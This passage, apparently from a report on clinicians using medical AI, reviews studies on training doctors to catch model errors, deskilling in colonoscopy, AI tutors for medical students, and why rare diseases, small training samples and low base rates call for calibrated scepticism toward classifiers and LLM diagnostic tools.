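Another approach is to let people see the software fail during training. The standard experiment comes from industrial process control. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Confirming each diagnosis required certain readings, and the researchers counted how many of these the participants looked up.

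The number of readings participants looked up measures checking directly, unlike the number of correct final answers. Participants who had seen the aid fail looked up more of the readings, though still not all of them. The experiment had only 24 participants, too few to show whether the extra checking also prevented wrong repairs.

A plant operator can confirm any diagnosis by looking at the right gauges, but a doctor may have nothing equivalent to check, or may look at the right finding and not recognise what it means. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians with no formal education in AI written records of real children, some with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested whether the child had autism. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were still right 67%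 of the time, while trainees were never right.

Judging by the percentages, only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the trainees' 0% is based on a handful of cases. The fully trained clinicians also did slightly worse when the software was right (56%), probably because the cases differed. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments in which experience protected doctors on familiar tasks, and much of the apparent skill at checking a model may be general medical expertise.

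Practice with failures could also teach too much suspicion. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites studies in which early mistakes by an algorithm led people to rely on it too little later. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 outputs. Before a course, clinicians reject 40% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its correct ones. Afterwards, they reject 60% and 15%. They now catch 30 errors instead of 20, but they also reject about 143 correct outputs instead of 48. A test that contained only planted errors would show the improvement but miss the increase in rejected correct outputs.

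Researchers have mostly used clinical simulations with planted errors, such as the mock intensive care ward in London, to assess physicians rather than train them, though the same equipment would work for both.

### Teaching where a particular model fails

A radiologist won't learn from a general course on AI that the department's own software does badly on portable X-rays. Teaching people about a particular model before they use it is called *onboarding*. In 2019, Carrie Cai and colleagues asked 21 pathologists what they would want to know about software for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual answers, the pathologists wanted to know the software's general strengths and weaknesses, how cautious its diagnoses tended to be and what its developers had designed it to do. The study didn't test whether this information would make pathologists more accurate.

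Mozannar and colleagues developed a way to teach this through examples. The learner goes through four steps with each one:

1. The learner answers a question or leaves it to the AI.
2. The learner sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and which of the two choices would have been better.
3. The learner sees two similar examples that call for opposite choices, one where it is better to rely on the AI and one where it isn't.
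4. The learner writes a rule saying which cases are like this one and what to do with them.

A program chooses the examples by repeatedly adding whichever one would prevent the most mistakes. This relies on the assumption that people treat a new case like the most similar example they remember, and fall back on their usual habits if nothing similar comes to mind. Each example has to represent a group of cases wide enough to be useful but narrow enough for one rule to hold. For the radiologist, "portable films" might be about right, but "chest X-rays" would be too wide.

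Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Workers who studied nine examples scored 58.2 out of 100 on the test, compared with 57.6 for untaught workers. The taught workers were at a disadvantage, because only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

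Only 25 of the 50 taught workers correctly identified which topics the AI was good or bad at. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as saying the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians, or rules that had nothing to do with the topic. Workers who learned the right lesson scored 62.8 and the others 53.5, although the first group may just have been paying more attention. In a third group, which saw examples chosen by an older method and no contrasting pairs, only 14 of 50 learned the right lesson. Even people who wrote down the right rule often failed to follow it.

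A later version worked better on one task and not at all on another. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), people and an AI were each about 79% accurate at an image recognition task. Working together without onboarding, they reached 77.2%. Onboarding raised this by 5.4 percentage points, making the pair more accurate than either alone. It had no effect on exam-style questions, where the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the people. The researchers think this was because of that gap and the explanations the AI gave. When a model is that much more accurate, accepting its answer is nearly always right, so knowing its weak spots helps little.

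The closest medical trial, *Tool or Tutor?* (He, Li and Puranam, 2025), took place at West China Hospital with 336 second-year medical students who had almost no experience of reading lung scans. After an hour's lecture on lung disease, the students watched a 25-minute recorded workshop. For half of them, the workshop included ten real cases on which an AI had outlined the suspicious spots and estimated the chance of cancer, and the lecturer talked through each annotation. All the students then judged whether 30 scans showed cancer, half of them with the AI's help and half without.

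Students rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 10. A correct answer added that number to their score and a wrong one subtracted it. Among students who took the test without AI, those from the AI workshop scored about 22 points higher. For a student with middling confidence, that equals about two more correct answers out of 30. Among students who had trained without AI, those who had it during the test scored about 60 points higher. Students who had it in both the workshop and the test scored highest.

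This trial has the control group that Qazi's lacks, but it measured how well students diagnosed cancer, not how often they rejected the AI's mistakes. The test was also the last step of the experiment, so nobody knows how long the gains lasted. The overall scores don't show that students who had AI only in the workshop, or only in the test, raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers than students who never had it. Sensitivity improved only among students who had it both times. If the same is true of doctors, those who learned on annotated scans could miss cancers when the software is down.

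### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Rising Researcher Academy's *Half using AI is worse than not using it at all* lists the three harms to skills that worry Abdulnour and colleagues as *deskilling*, *never-skilling* and *mis-skilling*. Deskilling is losing an ability, never-skilling is failing to develop it, and mis-skilling is learning the wrong thing from an AI's errors. Mis-skilling happened to the physicians who still believed an AI's meaningless labels after treating 60 fictitious patients. An experienced doctor who has got rusty may need only practice, but a trainee who never learned to read a scan has to be taught, and may not realise that anything is missing.

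In a US survey reported by Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The physician Rachael Bedard writes in *AI made me a better doctor. It’s made medicine students worse* that AI is making her better at her job, but she is confident that she has already mastered what doctors do, and her students haven't.

Some lost skills may stop mattering. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, told a conference that he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

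The comparison holds only if failures of the new technology can be handled with the technology itself, as they eventually could, to a large extent, in keyhole surgery. But when a hospital relies on doctors to catch a model's errors, their own skill is the safeguard, so they have to keep it while using the model. If a model clears normal mammograms alone, the hospital can perhaps accept that radiologists will get slower at reading them, but it still needs a plan for outages. Eric Poon of Duke Health said at the same event that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

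### The colonoscopy studies

The best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now draw a box around a suspicious growth on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

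Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using AI software to help detect adenomas. The doctors then used it for some patients and not others, and the researchers analysed only the 1,443 colonoscopies done without it, before and after it arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these in which an adenoma was detected fell from 28.4% before the software arrived to 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

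One possible reason is that doctors get used to waiting for the software's box to appear. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on.

But the Polish study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never got the software. Anything else that changed between the periods, such as the mix of patients, could have contributed to the fall. The centres were also doing many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Each period lasted only about three months, too short to tell whether the fall continued, levelled off or reversed.

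Pedersen and colleagues ran a larger study in Norway, with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found one or more polyps (growths of any kind) measuring at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
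| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the software than before getting it, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

This doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

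Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, doctors who move to a hospital without it would recover their skills. But in a hospital that uses it every day, doctors would have to work without the software during an outage, when their unaided skills were at their weakest.

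Okumura and colleagues, whose study Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also measured unaided colonoscopies after the software arrived, but over three years. They found no decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But over three years doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide some harm caused by the software.

Wang and Baiocchi define the quantity that would settle the matter, which they call the *skilling effect*:

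skilling effect = average result of clinicians who used the AI until now and have just lost it − average result now of clinicians who never had it

Suppose trainee endoscopists start with a detection rate of 25%. A year later, those who never used the software have reached 35%, and those who used it and then lost access to it have reached 30%. The second group has gained five points, but the skilling effect is minus five points because they would have learned more without the software.

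A before-and-after comparison is reasonable for experienced doctors whose skills are stable, but it can miss never-skilling. The inexperienced Norwegians' detection rate rose slightly between their first and last phases, but those phases were on average about 17 months apart. Nobody knows how much they would have improved in that time without the software.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the skilling effect by randomly assigning some clinicians to have the AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop using it at different times. Few researchers run trials like this. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how repeated use changes people's behaviour.

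One small study provides some evidence against never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the past records of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with detection software later did better when working independently. With six people and no random assignment, differences between the trainees or their teachers could easily explain the result.

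### Tutors that ask and tutors that answer

The effect of AI on students may depend on whether it gives them answers or makes them reason. Bihorac describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2026) with fourth-year medical students in China. One group could get answers from an AI on request. Another had an AI tutor that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A third worked through the hard cases without AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, all the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of the students who had started with the AI tutor, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked alone.

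The researchers randomly assigned 496 students and analysed 389 of them. If those 389 were split about evenly between the groups, the percentages represent roughly 32, 19 and 12 students. With those numbers, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the questioning tutor and no AI. The gap between the questioning and answering tutors is only just statistically significant, and the gap between the answering tutor and no AI is not significant. The missing fifth of the students could also have shifted the results, and a single case can favour one group by luck.

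The experiment suggests that students who got answers from an AI learned less than they could have from the same cases, but it doesn't show that they were worse off than with no AI. Bihorac, who teaches medicine, was struck that students left alone with a hard case learned no more than those who could ask for the answer. Even with the questioning tutor, three quarters of the students failed to reach the diagnosis.

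Fan and colleagues tested how well students diagnosed without AI, and didn't ask them to find an AI's mistakes. But students who can reach the diagnosis unaided should be more likely to notice such mistakes than the trainees in the autism study were.

Sample sessions from a separate project, *Beyond Socratic Questioning*, show how such a tutor can work. Students interviewed a simulated patient and filled in a table of possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each one. One student put chronic heart failure first. The tutor replied that the patient's breathlessness had started only a week earlier and was getting worse, and asked whether that fitted the diagnosis. The student then put acute heart failure at the top.

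In an earlier version, a student first suggested a kidney disease, and the tutor's questions became narrower until it practically gave the answer away by asking whether the symptoms might point to the heart. Human teachers do this too, especially when they are short of time.

A human teacher may be able to play the same role when students use an ordinary chatbot, but the evidence is thin. Ong and colleagues discuss a study in which 372 students used AI under supervision and reported that it helped their reasoning. But Hayden's students were poor judges of whether an AI had helped them. In Sri Lanka, *Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* compared 59 students whose tutor helped them criticise ChatGPT's output with 28 who used it alone. The researchers didn't assign students to the groups at random, and they tested knowledge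 of obstetrics and gynaecology, not how well students caught errors.

### A session built on this evidence

Nobody has tested a session that combines these methods, but the experiments suggest what one might contain. Suppose a teacher has 90 minutes with eight residents who are about to start using the pneumonia classifier from the earlier example. The classifier is right on 85% of films and makes most of its mistakes on portable ones.

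Beforehand, the teacher picks 18 old films with confirmed diagnoses, 12 for practice and 6 for a test at the end. The classifier was right on 8 of the practice films and wrong on 4. These are real mistakes, so they resemble what the residents will meet at work. Some films form contrasting pairs, such as two similar portable films of which the classifier misread only one.

1. *Reading alone (25 minutes).* Each resident reads the 12 films without the classifier and writes down a diagnosis, the main finding for it, the main finding against it and a confidence rating. A resident who gets most of them wrong needs more teaching on X-rays before any teaching on AI.
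2. *Reading with the classifier (15 minutes).* The residents see its outputs and decide whether to change their answers. They also note what they looked at before deciding. The teacher doesn't tell them how many outputs are wrong.
3. *Discussion (30 minutes).* The teacher reveals the diagnoses, but first asks residents which finding made them change their minds or hold firm. After looking at the contrasting pairs, each resident writes a one-sentence rule about when to doubt this classifier. The teacher goes through the rules and corrects them, since half of Mozannar's learners got theirs wrong.
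4. *Test (20 minutes).* The residents apply their rules to the last six films, because people who have written a good rule don't always follow it.

The teacher scores each resident on how many wrong outputs they rejected and how many correct ones. A resident who rejected all four wrong outputs in the practice set but also five of the eight correct ones has learned to distrust the classifier but not to tell when it is wrong. Before the residents leave, the teacher should tell them that the classifier's real error rate is 15%, not the one in three they have just seen. The teacher should also make sure they know the right diagnosis for every film, so that nobody learns one of the classifier's mistakes.

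The residents should repeat the exercise some months later with new films and read some of them without the classifier. This would show whether they still check and whether they can still read an X-ray unaided. A six-month gap is practical, since *Effects of Elaboration and Instructor Feedback on Retention of Clinical Reasoning Competence* describes a trial that followed medical students for that long.

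A hospital that can't train everyone at once could also run the missing trial. It would randomly choose which residents take the session first, then test both groups on the same films before the second group takes it. If untrained residents reject 40% of wrong outputs and the session raises this to 60%, the hospital would need about 95 decisions on wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four wrong outputs per resident, each group would need at least 24 residents, and probably more, because one resident's four decisions are likely to be similar. Few departments have that many residents, so several hospitals that use the same classifier would have to run the trial together.

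## When rare diseases and small training samples call for more skepticism

Residents can learn when to doubt a pneumonia classifier by studying their hospital's many pneumonia films, including some that the classifier misread. A hospital that sees a disease three times a year has too few cases for this kind of practice. Its clinicians have to rely on a general rule, usually to be more skeptical when a disease is rare because the model was trained on few examples of it.

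The rule to be more skeptical about rare diseases and small training samples combines three separate problems. The model may have learned to recognize the disease poorly. Its developers may have had too few patients to measure its accuracy. And even an accurate model will raise mostly false alarms if hardly anyone has the disease. Clinicians need to know which output to doubt, because poor learning often makes a model miss the disease, while a low base rate makes its alarms less believable.

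### Learning from few examples

Suppose developers train a classifier to distinguish a rare disease from a common one that looks similar, using the records of 10 patients with the rare disease and 990 with the common one. A certain rash is a strong clue, because it appears in 80% of patients with the rare disease and 2% of the others. But among the patients with the rash, 8 have the rare disease and about 20 have the common one. A classifier that picks the likelier diagnosis will label all 28 as having the common disease. It will do the same for everyone without the rash, so it will never diagnose the rare disease.

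With those numbers, the classifier makes the fewest errors by always choosing the common disease, so it is working as trained. But ordinary training counts every error equally, even though missing the rare disease may do far more harm than wrongly suspecting it.

Developers can counteract this by repeating the rare cases in the training data (oversampling) or leaving out some of the common ones (downsampling). If each rare case appears 99 times, the records with the rash include 792 of the rare disease and 20 of the common one, and the classifier will predict the rare disease for every patient with the rash. But among patients in the original proportions, that prediction will be right in only 8 of 28 cases. The classifier will also be far too confident, because 98% of the training records with the rash belonged to the rare disease.

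Small samples also make classifiers unstable, and repeating cases doesn't help with this. If half of all people with a disease have a particular symptom, about a third of all samples of ten patients will contain either three or fewer people with it or seven or more. A classifier trained on one sample might give the symptom almost no weight, and a classifier trained on another might depend on it. In a sample of 1,000 different patients, the share with the symptom would nearly always be between 47% and 53%, but copying the same ten patients 99 times would leave the share unchanged.

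Developers of rare-disease tools have often worked with samples of this size. *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases* (Faviez, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed ten years of research, up to August 2019. In studies of a single disease, the median dataset had 50 patients and the smallest had 7. Only two of the 61 studies of diagnosis after birth described a way to handle the imbalance between rare and common cases. Of the 29 tools that had learned entirely from data, only eight had been tested on patients from elsewhere. Newer tools may do better, but a hospital may still be using an old one.

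### Testing on few patients

A classifier might learn a disease well from a few dozen patients, but its developers would struggle to prove it. Suppose it gets 9 of 10 test cases right. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 55% to 99.7%. A model with a true accuracy of 55% would get 9 or more right about one time in 40, so the result can't rule out a model barely better than a coin toss. If the classifier got 900 of 1,000 right, a brochure would still call it "90% accurate", but the interval would be 88% to 92%.

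A model that gets 10 out of 10 test patients right could still have a true accuracy of 69%. A dataset of 50 patients doesn't help much, because developers have to keep the test patients out of the training data. If they train on 40, they have only 10 left for testing, and the accuracy estimate is just as uncertain.

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a rare disease, even in a bigger test that includes patients who have it. A model that correctly diagnosed 890 of 990 patients with common diseases but only 4 of 10 with a rare one would still be 89.4% accurate overall.

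*PhenoBrain* ranks possible rare diseases from a patient's recorded signs and symptoms, and its accuracy can vary widely between medical specialties. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* compares it with 50 physicians in five departments. In paediatrics, the correct diagnosis was among PhenoBrain's first three suggestions in 93% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians. In cardiology, PhenoBrain scored 40% and the physicians 58%. A cardiologist who relied on the study's title would wrongly conclude that PhenoBrain did better on the cardiology cases. But the scores are consistent with only 15 cases per department, which would put the uncertainty interval for PhenoBrain's cardiology score at about 16% to 68%, so the cardiologist can't be sure that physicians are better in cardiology either.

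A hospital can't easily fill the gap with its own patients. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within five percentage points, it would need roughly 140 people with the disease. At three patients a year, that would take 46 years, during which the developers would have replaced the model many times. For most rare diseases, clinicians should therefore treat the model's accuracy as unknown rather than low.

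### False alarms when almost nobody has the disease

Now suppose there is plenty of training data and the classifier is excellent, with 95% sensitivity and specificity. The disease affects 1 in 2,000 patients in general practice and 1 in 20 patients referred to a specialist clinic. The classifier would have to screen about 40,000 patients in general practice to encounter 20 with the disease, but only about 400 in the clinic.

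| | General practice | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,000 | 400 |
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 19 | 19 |
| False alarms | 1,999 | 19 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 50% |
| Patients without an alarm | 37,982 | 362 |
| Of these, patients with the disease | 1 | 1 |

In general practice, one in 106 of the software's alarms is correct, compared with one in two in the clinic, because the software's error rates are the same in both settings but the disease's base rate is higher in the clinic.

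Accuracy hides this difference, as it did in the breast screening example. The classifier is 95% accurate in both places, but in general practice a program that never diagnosed the disease would be 99.95% accurate and miss all 20 people who have it.

Clinicians can do the calculation for their own patients with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

For this classifier, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. In general practice, odds of 1 to 1,999 become 19 to 1,999. In the clinic, odds of 1 to 19 become 19 to 19, or even. The alarm is equally informative in both places. In general practice, it is a weak reason to treat anyone but might be a good reason for a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the classifier's, a second positive result would raise the probability of disease from about 1% to 15%. Whether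 the second test is worth doing depends on how invasive it is. Taking blood from 2,018 people to find the 19 with the disease may be sensible, but performing brain biopsies on all of them would not be.

The calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in every setting, but they often differ. Patients at a specialist clinic who don't have the disease tend to have something that resembles it, so they are harder to tell apart from those with the disease. If specificity in the clinic fell to 80%, there would be 76 false alarms and the positive predictive value would drop from 50% to 20%.

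### How people respond to a lopsided model

Unbalanced training data can also affect the judgment of the people who use the model. In an experiment, von Felten and colleagues used invented patient records to build two versions of the dengue screening tool mentioned near the start. One was trained on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue. The other was trained on records that were about nine-tenths dengue, so it favoured a disease that is rare in Europe. The unbalanced version scored 95.0% on its own training data but 73.2% on a balanced test set. The balanced version scored 82.8% and 81.9% respectively.

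Forty-six people in the UK, most of them with little medical knowledge, then used each version to diagnose 60 fictitious patients. The instructions described colds as extremely common and dengue as very rare. For each patient, participants read a list of vague symptoms, chose a disease, saw the tool's advice and could change their answer. Half of each version's advice was wrong, so the versions differed only in the kinds of mistakes they made.

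| | Balanced tool | Lopsided tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (accepting correct advice after a wrong first answer) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance (keeping a correct first answer against wrong advice) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Participants resisted more of the biased tool's wrong advice, but they also rejected nearly all its correct advice. Von Felten and colleagues think people noticed the bias and started disregarding the tool. Part of this underreliance may have been reasonable, though. Someone who has just read that dengue is very rare has good reason not to diagnose it from vague symptoms, even if the fictional patient turns out to have it.

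The tool still influenced participants. Its advice doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced version. Participants also chose dengue more often as they went on, even in their initial answers, before seeing any advice. They were fairly aware at first that dengue was rarer than a cold, but the tool gradually weakened that awareness. With the balanced version, participants chose dengue less often over time.

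Doctors know much more about base rates in their own field, so the drift might be smaller among them. But any drift would weaken the safeguard, described earlier, of having doctors record a first judgment before they see the model's output. The hundreds of outputs they had seen before would still influence that judgment.

### Does the rule hold for large language models?

LLMs learn about diseases mostly from text, not from labelled patient records. A disease that affects one person in a million may still have a textbook entry and a few dozen published case reports that describe its typical features. The amount written about a disease may therefore matter more than the number of patients who have it.

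*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system in which LLMs use more than 40 specialised tools and sources to produce a ranked list of diagnoses. Nature published the study in February 2026. The Next Web's *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases* reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was correct in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for five physicians who each had more than ten years of experience. When DeepRare also had genetic data, its first suggestion was correct in 69.1% of 168 cases, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser, an established tool that doesn't use an LLM.

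In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed RaDaR, an LLM small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and tested it in a randomised trial. They gave 84 Chinese physicians five real cases each from their own specialty, and 76 of them finished. Working from memory, the physicians diagnosed about 12% of the cases. They then retried the same cases using internet search, either alone or with RaDaR. Those with search alone diagnosed 28.0%, and those who also had RaDaR diagnosed 49.4% in about the same time.

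A physician who was more sceptical of RaDaR because the diseases were rare would probably have done worse. Rarity makes the model less accurate, but it can make a non-specialist even less accurate than the model.

The trial also produced a warning. Physicians rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Among wrong diagnoses, 65.9% came with a rating of 4 or 5 in the RaDaR group, compared with 27.1% in the other group. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

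| | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56 (28%) | 89 (49%) |
| Wrong, high confidence | 39 (20%) | 60 (33%) |
| Wrong, lower confidence | 105 (53%) | 31 (17%) |
| Total cases | 200 | 180 |

RaDaR reduced the share of wrong diagnoses from 72% to 51%, but raised the share that were both wrong and confident from 20% to 33%. This matters because a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may not keep looking or ask a colleague. Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The doctors were also working on written cases, so it is unknown whether they would have stopped looking with a real patient.

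### Where the language models are weak

LLMs still do worse on diseases with the least material to learn from. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave seven LLMs the admission records of 158 patients with nine rare blood diseases. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, listed the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 70.3% of cases. All seven did poorly on the same four diseases, including AL amyloidosis, in which abnormal proteins build up in the organs. Far fewer publications cover those four than most of the others.

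A shortage of publications can't fully explain the poor results for the four difficult diseases, because acquired haemophilia also had few publications and the models diagnosed it particularly well. The records of patients with those four diseases also contained fewer of the terms that point to the diagnosis. Even a model trained on enough information about a disease may fail to diagnose it if the patient's record contains too little evidence.

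Training data can be scarce for the rarest diseases. The real case reports used to train RaDaR covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Chen and colleagues had another LLM invent cases from a database of rare diseases and their symptoms, which raised coverage to about 33%. In tests with a smaller version of the model, the invented cases improved accuracy on these diseases by about 7 percentage points. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases were still missing from the training data because the database listed no symptoms for them.

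Extra training can also make an LLM behave more like a classifier with a small sample. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on example cases improved a model on similar patients but often made it worse on a new group with rare diseases, perhaps because it had memorised particular links between symptoms and diseases. But RaDaR, which was trained similarly, did well at four hospitals that had not supplied its training cases. Without a test on outside patients, a clinician therefore can't assume that a specialised medical model is better or worse than a general one.

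Ordinary hospital notes are a harder test than published case reports. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available LLMs to list the ten most likely rare diseases for each of 145 rare-disease patients from a large database of hospital records. The best model, Llama 3.3, missed about 60% of cases, and the worst missed 77%. A version of Llama with extra medical training did much worse than the general one. The models worked from lists averaging 128 findings per patient, far more than in earlier tests, and most of those findings presumably had nothing to do with the rare disease.

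These results probably make LLMs look worse than they are. All five models were small and are now old. They also saw only a list of extracted findings, not the notes themselves. When Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR such a list instead of the full record, the share of cases in which its five suggestions included the right diagnosis fell from 67% to 35% at one hospital and from 73% to 29% at another.

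The same study casts some doubt on DeepRare, which also relies heavily on extracted findings. At three hospitals, DeepRare's top five suggestions included the right answer in only about 32% to 63% of cases, 21 to 35 percentage points below RaDaR. But Chen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own model, and they did not have full access to two of DeepRare's components. The gap is better evidence of how much results depend on the form of the input than of which system is better.

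Rankings also change quickly. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that LLMs ranked below traditional rare-disease tools. A year later, RaDaR ranked first on the same collection of cases, with the right diagnosis among its top five in 48% of them. Part of the improvement could come from memorization, since the cases were published and RaDaR's underlying model may have been trained on them.

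### When the list is wrong

In a second part of the blood disease study, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases each, then saw o1's ten suggestions, and finally saw its reasoning. The suggestions helped recently trained doctors and doctors from other specialties enough that they were no longer significantly behind the haematologists, who didn't improve significantly.

When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong lists mislead clinicians, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds because they compared cases where the list contained the answer with cases where it didn't. Physicians who don't know the answer can't get it from a list that omits it, so a lack of improvement is not necessarily harm. Some answers did get worse, however, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't protect against this.

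The physicians gave low ratings to lists that lacked the right diagnosis, but they did so after learning the answer, so the ratings don't show whether they would have noticed the problem without it.

The models also tended to fail on the cases that the admitting doctors had found hard. This overlap in errors limits how much either can correct the other, but it wasn't complete. In some cases a model named a disease that the admitting doctor had missed, and in others the doctor was entirely right and the disease wasn't on the model's list.

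### The missing test

Every patient in these tests of DeepRare, RaDaR and the other LLMs had a rare disease, so the tests measured something like sensitivity. They can't show how often the models suggest a rare disease to someone with a common one. Such false alarms can outnumber correct detections when a classifier is used in general practice. The physicians in the RaDaR trial probably also expected rare diseases, since the enrolment survey had asked for their views on LLMs in rare disease diagnosis.

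An invented example shows why the missing number matters. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having a rare disease. An LLM lists the disease for 70% of patients who have it, about the rate of the best model in the blood disease study, and for 20% of similar patients who don't. Of 100 such patients, the LLM will list the disease for 7 who have it and 18 who don't, so seeing it on the list raises the chance to 28%. The LLM will leave it out for 3 who have it and 72 who don't, so not seeing it lowers the chance to 4%.

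If the model listed the disease for only 2% of the patients without it, a listing would raise a patient's chance of having the disease to about 80%. If the model did not list it, the chance would still be about 3%. To know how seriously to take a suggestion, a hospital also needs to run the model on patients with common diseases, who are much easier to find.

### Which outputs to doubt

The general rule about rare diseases needs to account for the type of model and its latest output about the patient.

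| | Classifier | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Names the rare disease | Probably a false alarm where the disease is uncommon, especially if developers oversampled it in training. Multiply the odds, then decide whether a second test is worthwhile. | A possibility worth checking, particularly for a doctor who would not have thought of it. The rate of false alarms is mostly unknown. |
| Doesn't name it | Means little if the model had few examples, and nothing if the disease isn't one of its categories. | Doesn't rule the disease out, especially if little has been written about it or the notes are thin. |

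A model whose only categories are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" cannot report a rare lung disease, however many examples its developers collected. It may correctly label the film "no pneumonia", or label it "pneumonia" because that is the closest match. Neither label is evidence about the rare disease, but a doctor in a hurry could take "no pneumonia" to mean a clean film, or "pneumonia" to explain the patient's cough.

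If the classifier in the earlier table doesn't flag a patient in general practice, that patient has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of having the disease. That is reassuring mainly because the chance was only 1 in 2,000 to begin with. In the specialist clinic, the same result leaves a 1 in 362 chance. If a doctor already strongly suspects the disease, the remaining chance could be high enough to justify more tests.

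How sceptical a doctor should be also depends on what the doctor does next. If a model wrongly suggests a rare disease and the doctor orders a specific blood test, the patient loses some time and money and worries unnecessarily. A wrong suggestion of a common disease can delay the correct diagnosis by years if the doctor stops looking. Chen and colleagues cite an average wait of 6.2 years for a rare disease diagnosis. Doctors should therefore be most sceptical of an output that would end the search while some finding remains unexplained, even though the model has trained on thousands of examples of the disease it names.

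### Other warning signs

Rarity is only one reason to expect more errors than usual. A doctor can spot several others without knowing how the model works, which makes them suitable for the information a hospital gives its staff:

- *The patient differs from those in the training data.* Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, interviewed 20 people, mostly clinicians and data scientists, about software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Some worried that it would work less well for some ethnic groups. A syndrome with 50 known photographs may have only two or three from a particular group, so a common disease in a person from that group can present the same small-sample problem as a rare one.
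- *The equipment is new or the recording is poor.* Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that radiologists need to know, for example, that a certain tool will be wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. A radiologist can often see that a scan is blurred.
- *The notes are sparse.* On one large collection of rare disease cases, RaDaR's top five included the right diagnosis in 70% of cases when it had the test results, but only 43% when the record stopped before them. A list of symptoms typed from memory is likely to leave out more than either record did.
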